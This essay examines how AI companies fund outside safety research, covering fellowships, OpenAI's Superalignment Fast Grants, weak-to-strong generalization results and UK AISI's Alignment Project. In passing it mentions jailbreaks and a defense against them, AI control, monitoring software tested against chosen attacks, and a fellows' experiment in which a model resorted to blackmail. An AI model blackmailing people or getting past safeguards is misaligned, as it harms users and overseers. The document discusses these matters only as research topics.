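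Aghion and colleagues' model of research helps explain why close direction could suit newcomers better than established scientists. In the model, a firm has to pay researchers extra for giving up their freedom. A newcomer with no project of her own gives up less, and may want the direction because she learns from it. She is also less likely than an experienced researcher to choose a useful approach on her own. Both differences favor direction, even at a stage of research when an experienced theorist would be better placed at a university.

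A company is also more likely to use the results of research it directs closely. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, from only a handful of examples. Anthropic describes this as a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards, the protections it applies to models that might help someone make, for example, a biological weapon. Anthropic needed such a method and had staff who could use it, whereas it might not need an unexpected theorem or have staff who could apply one.

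This is a good defense of fellowships as training, but it is weaker as a claim about the variety of research, because fellows learn their judgment from people with a particular view of what is promising. Anthropic recruits physicists and mathematicians as well as computer scientists, and they may notice things its staff would miss. But all the fellows choose from the same list of projects and learn from the same mentors. If those mentors share a mistaken assumption about how alignment works, they will pass it on to many of the people best placed to question it.

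### Does the hiring drain independent research?

Critics can also object that the fellowships take people away from universities and nonprofits. A researcher who joins an AI company no longer acts as an outside check on it and may need its permission to publish. If the companies hire the most promising newcomers every few months, independent groups may struggle to find staff.

Anthropic replies that it has helped "many more" fellows into full-time safety work at other organizations. It does not give a number or say how many of those organizations are independent. A former fellow who joins OpenAI would presumably count. The claim could well be true, but outsiders cannot check it without a list of where fellows went.

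Even a complete list would not show what the fellows would have done without the program. Suppose that out of 100 fellows, 35 join Anthropic and 25 join independent safety groups. If 10 of the 100 would otherwise have worked in independent safety research, the program has added 15 people to that field, but if 40 would have, it has removed 15. Anthropic aimed the first cohort mainly at mid-career professionals who wanted to move into safety. Few of them were probably on their way to an independent safety group, so the first cohort is more likely to have added independent researchers than removed them. A later cohort with many doctoral students in AI safety could have the opposite effect.

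Anthropic sees fellows work for four months and can make them offers before most other employers know how good they are. Independent groups then choose among the fellows who received no offer or turned one down. These groups might gain researchers overall and still miss many of the strongest. Some excellent fellows, though, will refuse a company job on principle or to choose their own questions.

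Ending the fellowships would not stop companies from hiring independent researchers. Of the 18 OpenAI mentors at MATS, two previously worked at UK AISI and another, Arnesen, worked in an alignment research group at New York University. Companies can recruit people like these directly because their work is already public. The fellowships mainly help companies find people who have not yet done any safety research, so hiring them usually takes nobody away from an independent group. Losing independent researchers to companies therefore seems a smaller worry than the risk that fellows all learn the same approach.

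### What the view predicts

If the fellowships extend the companies' agendas, most fellows' projects should follow from something their mentors had already published or were working on. When a company starts a new safety team, fellows should be working on that team's subject within a cohort or two, and when a company drops a subject, projects on it should stop. Under the first view, those projects should continue, because outsiders are most useful on subjects the company has dropped.

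If this view is right, most projects should also answer the question they started with, even if the answer is disappointing. If many fellows instead failed at their main aim and published a by-product, that would suggest the projects were more ambitious than this view implies. It would also count against the view if a company gave fellows a second term after their ideas failed, or accepted people whose projects no mentor had proposed.

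The view applies less well to grants and joint funds. A company can choose grantees who share its interests, but it has less say once the work begins. Recruitment also does little to explain grants to professors with permanent posts, since few of them are looking for a job at an AI company. A company that only wanted to recruit would spend its money on students and people changing careers. The Alignment Project supports established academics on projects that UK AISI selected, so OpenAI's $7.5 million for it needs some other explanation.

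## The view that the money buys influence and reputation

Critics of company funding make three claims. The first is that grants and fellowships improve a company's image while it cuts its own safety work. The second is that researchers who take the money, or hope to, avoid work that would displease the company. The third is that company money draws the whole field toward questions the companies prefer. Any of these could be true without the others. A company might fund excellent research purely for publicity, and a well-meaning company might still narrow the field because so many people depend on its money.

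### Announcements and image

On the morning of April 6, 2026, *The New Yorker* published an investigation of OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. OpenAI announced its new Safety Fellowship on social media at 12:12 p.m. that day, according to The Next Web. Farrow pointed out the timing. The journalists had asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, which concerns AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A representative asked what they meant by existential safety and said it was "not, like, a thing". The journalists also reported that OpenAI no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings.

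OpenAI cannot have put the fellowship together in a few hours, because the program already had start and end dates, mentors, an application form and desks in Berkeley. But the journalists had asked OpenAI for interviews, so it knew they were working on a story and could have chosen the announcement date to soften the coverage. The fellowship would have been only a partial answer. The article was largely about whether people could trust Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

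Coincidences like this are also more common than they look. If a damaging story about OpenAI's safety work appears on one working day in 25, and OpenAI makes ten safety announcements a year, the chance that at least one announcement falls on the same day as such a story by accident is about one in three. Critics will notice that announcement and forget the rest. Even proof that OpenAI chose the date for publicity would not show why it created the program or whether the research will be any good.

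The record of OpenAI's own teams is better evidence. The company dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after failing to give it the computing power it had promised (Fortune, 2024). It closed its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, the same month it announced its grant to the Alignment Project. In 2023, however, OpenAI launched the Fast Grants about half a year after it set up the Superalignment team, so that program at least did not replace in-house work.

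Closing a team also does not always end its research, because the staff may continue it elsewhere in the company. OpenAI still had enough safety researchers in 2026 to supply 18 mentors to MATS. The closures are some evidence that in-house work shrank, but to show that it did, critics would need to know how many people and how much computing power OpenAI assigned to safety each year.

A company can want good publicity and still pay for good research. The tobacco industry did both, according to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares tobacco companies' funding of universities with that of large technology companies. In 1986 the industry's Council for Tobacco Research boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of the work was sound, but most of the money went to research unrelated to tobacco's health effects. In a 1990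 trial in Mississippi, the defense showed jurors a list of the universities and medical schools that had received the money.

Historians know why the council paid for this research because lawsuits forced the tobacco industry to release its internal documents. No such documents exist for the technology companies, and Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that these companies set out to influence academics. They also concede that technology companies, unlike tobacco companies, are widely thought to have done more good than harm. The comparison still supports the narrow point that good papers do not prove a funder wants an answer to the question it says it cares about, so it is necessary to check which questions it funded.

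### Whether grantees avoid unwelcome work

Companies themselves argue that funding biases research when a rival provides the money. Abdalla and Abdalla note that Google once questioned a nonprofit's critical reports about it on the grounds that Oracle, a competitor, had funded the group.

Medicine has the best evidence on this. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies with other sponsors. The table gives the main results. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in company-sponsored studies.

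| Outcome | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results favor the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Conclusions favor the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Results on harms favor the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 | – |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. There is too little evidence on harms to tell whether sponsored and independent studies differ.

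Lundh and colleagues could not attribute the gap to poor methods. Sponsored studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients to treatments and following them up, and were better at concealing who had received which treatment. One likely explanation is the choice of comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, in which most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Even a well-run trial of this kind does not show whether a competitor's drug works better. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* adds that sponsors can influence how researchers conduct a study and whether they report it fully.

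The review does not prove that sponsorship caused the whole difference, because companies may choose to test the drugs most likely to work. But this would not explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often.

Some AI safety research closely resembles a drug trial, and the medical evidence probably applies well to it. Suppose a company pays a researcher to test software it sells for monitoring AI agents. The researcher could choose attacks that the software was built to catch, run the test honestly and report a high success rate. The paper might contain no errors and still give the software's buyers too much confidence in it.

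The comparison with drug-company funding applies less well to research that looks for faults, which makes up much of the field. A drug company wants to hear that its drug works, but an AI company may be glad to learn about a weakness before its customers do. Anthropic's fellows also work mostly with open-source models, so many of their results are not about the sponsor's product. Other researchers can often repeat an AI experiment within days if the code and model are public, while repeating a drug trial can take years. A mathematical proof is valid no matter who paid for it, though the funder can still influence which theorem people try to prove.

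Researchers with more to lose also have more reason to avoid offending a sponsor. A professor with a permanent post can offend a company and keep her job and salary. A fellow four months from unemployment, in a program that sends over a third of its members to jobs at the sponsor, has more reason to be careful. Even if nobody threatens her, she may choose to study faults in open-source models rather than whether the company kept its safety promises. This kind of caution is very hard to measure because no one sees the papers that researchers decide not to write.

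Companies can reply that programs such as the Fast Grants and the Anthropic fellowship expect researchers to publish. This does make it harder for a company to bury a finished study, but Lundh and colleagues found the bias even in published results. The expectation to publish also comes too late to affect the choice of question, and it does not stop a researcher from describing a bad result favorably.

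A company can also point to funded work that embarrassed it, such as the blackmail experiment by Anthropic's fellows, which could make customers wary of the AI agents the company sells. The experiment is good evidence that fellows can report alarming behavior in AI models, but weaker evidence that they could criticize the company's decisions. A paper on the dangers of AI agents in general can even help a company that presents itself as more careful than its competitors. Stronger evidence would be a funded paper arguing that the company had released a model too early or had broken its own safety policy, followed by another grant to the same researcher.

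### Whether company money moves the whole field

Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 tenure-track computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for financial ties to large technology companies. They could identify the funding history of 149, of whom 77 (52 percent) had received grants or awards directly from such a company. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 of 33 (58 percent) had received this funding. When they also counted past jobs at the companies and support during graduate study, they found financial ties for 32 of the 33.

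These percentages are probably too high, because professors who have received awards may be more likely to list their funding online. If none of the professors with unknown funding had taken company money, the 52 percent would fall to 29 and the 58 percent to 39. The search also treated a small award from 15 years earlier the same as a large current grant. All four universities are unusually rich and prominent. Most importantly, Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether funded professors studied different questions from the rest.

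*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing this, using the funding acknowledgments in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded about 10 percent of the papers published from 2018 to 2022, while public and nonprofit bodies funded 51 percent. The median company-funded paper received 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. Company-funded papers therefore had disproportionate influence, though this may just be because companies are good at picking strong researchers.

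Company-funded papers also drew on a slightly narrower range of subjects. The ten fields they cited most accounted for 77 percent of their citations, compared with 75 percent for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 72 percent for unfunded papers. Papers with public or nonprofit funding leaned more toward theory. These differences are small and come from AI research as a whole, and the data end in 2022, before most of the programs in this field began. The data don't suggest that companies control academic AI research through grants, although acknowledgments leave out some gifts, free computing and other help.

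Companies and universities differ more clearly in the subjects they choose within safety research. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, sorted 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies concentrated increasingly on alignment and testing before release, and left research on ethics and bias to the universities. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers dealt with high-risk matters after release, such as persuasion, medical use or legal liability. Academics may neglect these subjects partly because companies hold the data on how people use their models, which would make access to data a bigger problem than grants.

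Strauss and colleagues compared employers, not funders, so their figures cannot show how a grant affects a professor's choices. The figures do suggest a possible difficulty for the view that companies leave long shots to outsiders. A critic who thinks the field neglects the harms of current products could see a grant for even ambitious alignment theory as part of that neglect, because it would pay a talented person to think about future models instead of the company's current ones.

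Social media research is a warning about how far this can go. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and found that 49 percent had an author with recent funding from, collaboration with or employment at Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Papers with these ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work, where one would expect to find harms that the companies had caused.

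A company can produce this pattern without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 50 researchers study users' behavior, 50 study the design of platforms, and each publishes one paper a year. A company then funds 20 of those who study users, and each of them starts publishing two papers a year. The share of papers about users rises from 50 to 58 percent, although every researcher is still studying what she wanted to study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether the companies selected people in this way or changed what they worked on. They did find that support was concentrated, with 10 percent of the authors in their data accounting for 79 percent of the years of company support.

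Other industries have similar patterns. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies of corporate influence across different fields. Nineteen showed that companies favor research on things they can sell, according to the University of Sydney (2018). An earlier study of food-industry projects found that 40 percent concerned lack of exercise and 10 percent highly processed food. However, *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some researchers found no significant change in academic agendas. It also criticizes studies on both sides for relying on case studies, or on surveys of people who may not notice what influences them.

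The companies' best answer to this claim is to let a third party choose the projects. UK AISI does this for the Alignment Project, so a contributing company cannot quietly pass over its critics. The protection is incomplete because an organization that hopes for another contribution may hesitate to offend its contributors, and because the fund's subject is set before anyone applies. Philanthropic money, such as Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, also helps by giving researchers who dislike company money somewhere else to apply.

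### Grant terms that would protect independence

A company can address some of these worries in the grant agreement. Useful terms would include the following.

- People outside the company choose the projects, and the fund publishes a list of awards.
- Researchers may publish without the company's approval. The company may read a paper first for a short, fixed period, for instance to fix a security hole.
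- The company cannot stop or reduce payments because it dislikes a result.
- Researchers own their data, code and results, and may continue the work with another funder.
- Researchers may criticize the company and its products, during the grant and afterward.
- Papers disclose who paid and what the company's staff did in designing, running and writing up the work.

The right to publish without approval matters because companies often restrict it elsewhere. Devji and Busse (2017), in *Cochrane in CORR®: Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, report that agreements limiting what academic authors may publish are common in drug and device trials. *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study*, which draws on the industry's internal documents, recommends disclosing the sponsor's role as well as its money. A fellow's paper might name the company as funder without disclosing that a mentor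 employed there had proposed the question and revised the conclusions.

Voluntary disclosure works badly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found industry ties for 42 percent of the 227 social media papers whose authors declared no competing interests. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) report in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* that the main association for research on language processing did not require a conflict-of-interest statement, although more than a third of the papers they counted for 2024 had an author from industry. Abdalla and Abdalla want researchers to post their full funding history online, but think disclosure mostly reveals a problem without solving it. They argue that people who study the effects of a company's technology on society should not take its money. They are less concerned about technical research, which would cover much alignment work, and suggest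 that companies could pay national funding bodies instead of individuals.

None of the main programs is known to have all six terms. People outside the companies choose the Alignment Project's grant recipients. Researchers funded through the multi-agent safety call normally keep their intellectual property, though the funders' own conditions could make this protection vary between awards. OpenAI expected Fast Grant recipients to publish but chose them itself. Anthropic's fellows also publish, but their mentors at the company see the results long before anyone else.

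OpenAI's fellowship is the hardest to judge because OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether fellows must make their work public, whether the company may review it first, or who will own it. The fellows' agreements may cover all of this. OpenAI could easily answer most of these questions by publishing a blank copy of the agreement.

A right to publish can also be less useful than it seems. OpenAI can limit the evidence that Apollo Research shows for its conclusions, so if the two disagree, a reader may have to decide whom to believe without seeing all the evidence. Grant-funded researchers who use public models can release everything, but they learn less about the company.

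### What critics should expect to find

If companies fund outside research mainly for reputation and influence, new programs should tend to follow bad publicity and begin when in-house safety budgets are flat or falling. Support should fade once public attention moves on. One announcement within hours of one article is weak evidence for this, but the same pattern across ten or more programs would be hard to dismiss.

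If this view is right, funded projects should also avoid examining the company's own conduct. They might study faults in AI models generally, or very distant problems, but rarely whether the funder tested a model properly or kept a commitment. Researchers who publish damaging findings about the funder should also find it harder to get a second grant than equally good researchers who do not.

Funding ambitious theory is poor evidence against this view. A grant to a complexity theorist looks generous, carries little risk of embarrassment and may cost less than an advertising campaign. But a company that wanted a fallback in case its own methods failed would make the same grant, so the choice of topic doesn't reveal the motive. Better evidence would be whether the company's staff later read the results and tried them on a real model. A company that cared only about its reputation would have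 no reason to do either once it had announced the grant.

Critics would have to reconsider this view if a company gave money without publicity, raised its in-house and outside spending together for several years, or renewed the grant of a researcher who had publicly shown that the company's safeguards did not work.

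## Whose questions were funded: OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

In July 2023 OpenAI published the research agenda of a new safety team, and in December it listed the research it wanted outsiders to do on the same problem. If OpenAI was leaving long shots to outsiders, the list should differ from the agenda.

### The team and its plan

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* on July 5, 2023. The team was led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They aimed to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use a vast amount of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of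 the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

OpenAI called this an "incredibly ambitious goal" and admitted that it might fail. OpenAI was therefore trying a long shot in-house, which fits poorly with the view that companies leave long shots to outsiders. It also described the problem as fundamentally one of machine learning and urged machine learning experts to join even if they had never worked on alignment. Its call for grant applications made much the same appeal.

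### The offer

On December 14, 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. Grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million and lasted one to two years, according to a notice from UTS, a university in Sydney. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI hoped to pay the computing money directly to the students so that they would control it. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. Applications were due by February 18, 2024, and OpenAI promised a decision within four weeks of the deadline.

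The original plan tied more of the money to OpenAI's own research. In a talk dated December 9, five days before the launch, OpenAI's Collin Burns previewed the team's first paper. He said the company would give $7 million in grants, plus more than $2 million in prizes for the best work building on that paper over the next year. OpenAI then dropped the prizes and moved the money into the grants. This probably made the program a little better suited to long shots, because the prizes would have gone only to work that built on one OpenAI paper and had already succeeded, while grants fund research that may fail.

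OpenAI did not say how much of the $10 million came from Eric Schmidt. Best of AI, a site that summarizes technology news, refers only to "a portion". A commenter on Yadav's forum post put Schmidt's share at half or more but gave no source.

The tax returns of OpenAI's nonprofit parent offer some support for the comment. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 lists $5,023,159 in contributions, up from $1,611 the year before. A $5 million gift from Schmidt would explain the increase and would be half of the program's funding. The totals do not identify the donor, so somebody else may have given the money.

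If Schmidt gave through the nonprofit, his share was probably not much more than half. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists only $4,433 in contributions, so no second large payment arrived that year. He could also have paid some recipients directly. The best estimate is about half, which would put OpenAI's share at around $5 million.

### The paper behind the call

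The first direction in the call was weak-to-strong generalization, the subject of the paper Burns had previewed. He wrote it with Pavel Izmailov and ten colleagues, including Sutskever and Leike. There are no superhuman models to experiment on, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

OpenAI's experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. Its labels included its mistakes.
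2. They trained a much larger model, the "student", on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. They called this result the ceiling.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score)

For example, suppose the small supervisor gets 60 percent of answers right and the ceiling is 90 percent. If the student gets 75 percent right, it has recovered 15 points of the 30-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 50 percent. A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

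The students nearly always beat their supervisors, though by how much depended on the task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training on the weak labels | Effect of the best method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students | With the weakest supervisor and largest student, the median rose from about 25% to nearly 80% |
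| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; above 40% for some small gaps in size | Training a chain of models, each somewhat larger than the last, helped, especially for large students |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 10%; almost never above 20% | Still far from the ceiling |

The large gain on the language tasks came from a small change in training that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. In the example above, a PGR of 80 percent would bring the student to 84 percent correct.

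The poor result on chatbot answers matters more for safety. Developers train models such as ChatGPT partly with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. If the reward model is barely more accurate than its weak supervisor, the model it helps to train may learn the supervisor's mistakes. The researchers concluded that current training methods would probably work poorly on superhuman models without new techniques.

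They also described two ways the experiment's results could be too optimistic. A large model today has probably not learned to predict a small model's mistakes, while a future model may be able to predict people's mistakes very well and simply copy them. Today's models have also been trained on a great deal of human work of the quality the researchers wanted from them. A future model may have been trained on no examples of superhuman work, so its superhuman abilities could be harder to draw out.

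A member of Burns's audience also asked how anyone would know that a student had learned the right thing when there were no correct answers to check against. Burns left most of the answer to future work. Later theory has clarified when the method can succeed. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that the supervisor's quality, including how well its confidence matches its accuracy, limits the student's performance. The paper's analysis also suggests that training the student too long on weak labels makes it copy their errors, which OpenAI's researchers had seen in their experiments.

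The topic suited academics. Burns told his audience that the experiments needed little computing power and no background in alignment, that OpenAI would release its code, and that his listeners could probably do "much better than us". Researchers could use any pair of models, so they did not need OpenAI's newest one. Outsiders could make real progress, but on a question that OpenAI's team had just addressed in its first paper.

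### The call and the team's agenda

The team's July agenda had five parts: scalable oversight, generalization, robustness, automated interpretability and adversarial testing. The table matches them with the directions in the December call.

| Direction in the call | Closest item on the team's own agenda | Off-roadmap for OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Generalization, the subject of the team's first paper | No |
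| Scalable oversight | Scalable oversight | No |
| Interpretability, perhaps leading to an AI lie detector | Automated search for problems in a model's internals | No, though some methods might be |
| Adversarial robustness | Automated search for bad behavior | No |
| Evaluations and testbeds | Robustness work, and adversarial testing with deliberately misaligned models | Mostly not |
| Honesty | No separate item, but the team's paper treats it as a related problem | Mostly not |
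| Chain-of-thought faithfulness | None named | Possibly |
| Other directions | – | Depends on the proposal |

The call's three main directions were all on the team's July 2023 agenda. The clearest candidate for a direction outside the team's plans is chain-of-thought faithfulness, which concerns whether the reasoning a model writes out is what actually led to its answer. The agenda does not mention it, but OpenAI may still have had people working on it. OpenAI also expected its priorities to change and planned to add new research areas, so the agenda was probably incomplete by December.

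Describing each direction in more detail would reveal more gaps. For instance, the team wanted to automate interpretability, so studying one small network by hand would have been a different kind of work. The call also welcomed topics it did not list, and its published terms would have allowed a mathematician to propose proving that a certain kind of oversight must fail. She would have had less encouragement than an experimentalist, though, because OpenAI described alignment on the program page as "a solvable machine learning problem" and named no theoretical topics.

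In 2023 OpenAI mainly wanted more people working on its own research problems. Burns came close to saying so in his talk, where he said that researchers had ideas about what to do, but the field needed more people doing it. By February 2026 OpenAI was asking outsiders for conceptual work that might not fit any company's plans.

A call like this gives a company little protection if a shared assumption proves wrong. If small models turn out to be a poor substitute for human supervisors, most projects on weak-to-strong generalization lose their value at once. The call also covered several other subjects, so the grants varied more than this example suggests, but most probably relied on experiments with existing models.

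### Selection and recipients

OpenAI chose 50 projects from about 2,700 proposals, according to the University of Virginia, which had one of the winners. That is an acceptance rate of 1.9 percent, consistent with the rate of below 2 percent in University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024). If all $10 million went to these projects, the average award was $200,000.

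The schedule left little time to consider unusual ideas. To answer 2,700 applicants in four weeks, OpenAI had to decide about 135 cases every working day. It advised applicants to keep the main application short and to explain crisply what they would do and why it mattered. That is easier for a researcher improving a known method, because the reviewer already knows the background, than for someone who thinks the known methods rest on a mistake. But a slower process with several committees can also eliminate odd proposals, since one reviewer's doubts may be enough. OpenAI has not published its scores or its reviewers' names, so there is no way to tell which effect was stronger.

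Few of the 50 projects are publicly known. Yu Meng, an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Virginia, won a grant for a project on making AI training safer. Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, led a successful proposal on interpretability. Constantin Venhoff, a doctoral student, had developed the research agenda at its core, and the grant was to pay for his work on it. Venhoff therefore had much more say over his question than a company fellow who chooses from a mentor's list, even though OpenAI also studied interpretability.

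Tax records suggest there were other recipients. Kindora, a database of grants, lists a large award from OpenAI's nonprofit to Harvard University for "superalignment research". Impala's *OpenAI Inc* lists Carnegie Mellon University as a recent grantee but does not specify the program. More than a dozen universities received research grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2024, according to AllMind AI's *OpenAI Nonprofit Gave $7.5 Million in 2024 Before Restructuring*, a summary of a news report. These grants match the Fast Grants in date and size, so many of the universities were probably recipients.

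The nonprofit cannot have paid for the whole program in 2024. It gave away $7,610,333 that year, including $1 million to the AI Safety Fund, a separate program. That leaves at most $6.6 million for Fast Grants, and some of that went to other causes. Impala counts about 20 grants for the year, far fewer than the 50 winners. OpenAI also reported that the nonprofit had given no more than $5,000 to foreign organizations, or to individuals in the United States. The money for Oxford, and any computing money paid directly to American students, must therefore have come from another source or in another year. These records don't show whether OpenAI spent the full $10 million.

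The two projects with a published subject both seem to fit the team's agenda, judging from short university announcements, but two projects out of 50 are weak evidence. If ten of the 50 had fallen outside the agenda, two projects picked at random would both have fit it 64 percent of the time. The call for proposals is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted.

### What happened after the team was dissolved

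The team was already in trouble when the grants opened. In November 2023 Sutskever had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and Altman had returned within days. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team, Sutskever had no part in directing it after Thanksgiving, three weeks before the grants launched. OpenAI still listed him among the contributors to the announcement.

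Kahn's sources agreed that the team never received anything close to the promised 20 percent. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Most sources said the shortage got worse after Altman's return, while one said it had existed from the start. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The promise was also ambiguous. According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent at first with most of the total in the fourth year. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of the *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent. That could have fit the last of these schedules, but the team didn't last until the fourth year.

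Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, two months after grant recipients had been due to hear about their awards. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people, to other parts of the company. Fortune reported that Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu had also left by late August, so OpenAI had lost at least five of the paper's 12 authors.

Those who left included several of the people best able to use the grantees' results, and they left when most grantees were probably just starting work. OpenAI has not said who read the grantees' quarterly updates after May, or whether the planned office hours took place.

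OpenAI's priorities changed too. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's resignation with a statement stressing rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theory about controlling future ones. If so, some projects that had been on OpenAI's roadmap in March were off it by June, though the research had not changed. At least one project went ahead, since Oxford announced its grant in November 2024, six months after the team had gone, and by then OpenAI may have been unintentionally funding a few long shots by outside researchers.

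OpenAI had hoped to continue the student fellowships if the first year went well, but there is no sign of a second round of fellowships or grants. Grantable, another grant database, still lists the program as open, although the only known deadline passed in February 2024. Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, later ran its own $10 million AI safety program, for which OpenAI provided free access to its models.

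OpenAI does not appear to have published a full list of recipients or an evaluation of the program. It could have written an evaluation from the proposals, quarterly updates and published results. Even a two-page table listing the aim and outcome of each of the 50 projects would show how many were long shots and how many failed.

### Which view the grants fit

The Fast Grants best fit the part of the second view that says companies use outside programs to extend their own research. OpenAI's team identified its main problems and invited outsiders to work on them. When the company dissolved the team, it apparently let the program lapse. A company that relied on outsiders for long shots would have had more reason to pay them once its own staff had turned to nearer-term problems. But OpenAI may have planned only one round from the start, so the timing is not conclusive.

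The recruitment part of the second view fits these grants less well. OpenAI wanted to bring new people into the field and invited recipients to talk with its researchers, but it did not supervise recipients closely enough to judge them as it could judge a fellow. Many of the grants went to universities, where professors already had jobs.

Chips were scarce inside OpenAI, whereas the grants required only cash, perhaps half of it Schmidt's. That helps explain why the company offered outsiders funds for computing while refusing chips to its own team, a contrast that critics can cite as evidence that the money was for reputation. A company interested mainly in publicity would also have had good reason to advertise its 50 winners, and OpenAI mostly left that to the universities. However, a simpler explanation for this is that OpenAI had lost the team that ran the program.

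OpenAI let recipients propose their own questions and methods, which gives the first view some support. A few may have used that freedom to try something that nobody at the company would have tried. The overall aim was also very ambitious, but it was OpenAI's own, and its team had already planned or begun most of the work that the company asked outsiders to do.

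## Whose questions were funded: joint funds with governments and foundations

OpenAI chose both the topics and the winners for the Fast Grants. When companies pay into a joint fund, other people can make those choices, so joint funds are the most likely place to find projects that no company would have chosen.

### Who runs the Alignment Project and who pays

Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the Canadian research organization CIFAR backed UK AISI's Alignment Project from its launch in July 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI's contribution of £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million total. AWS offered £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The partners' announcements give no amounts for Anthropic or Microsoft.

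The Alignment Project's £27 million fund is large for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, roughly a third as much.

UK AISI wrote the list of topics in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, which covers 11 areas, from information theory and cryptography to interpretability and AI control (stopping a model from doing harm even if it tries to). The institute says it deliberately chose areas that AI safety researchers underrate. It also acknowledges that many of the alignment questions concern scalable oversight and debate (a method in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges) because its teams and their collaborators had worked on these subjects.

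Applicants could propose questions that were not on the list. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* pointed them to other organizations' lists for ideas, including those of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so some applicants may have proposed a question from a company's list. Every project had to help prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, or help design systems that do not attempt such actions, so a study of how chatbots affect lonely teenagers would probably have been out of scope.

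Seven outside experts advise on the fund's direction. Two have ties to AI companies. Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Two others, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praised the project on UK AISI's website for seeking provable guarantees. Experiments on language models, which make up most company safety research, cannot provide such guarantees.

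### From 800 applications to 60 projects

UK AISI's *How to apply* and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) set out the process.

1. Researchers had six weeks to submit a short expression of interest. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with a university, nonprofit, company or other research body, which ruled out most doctoral students.
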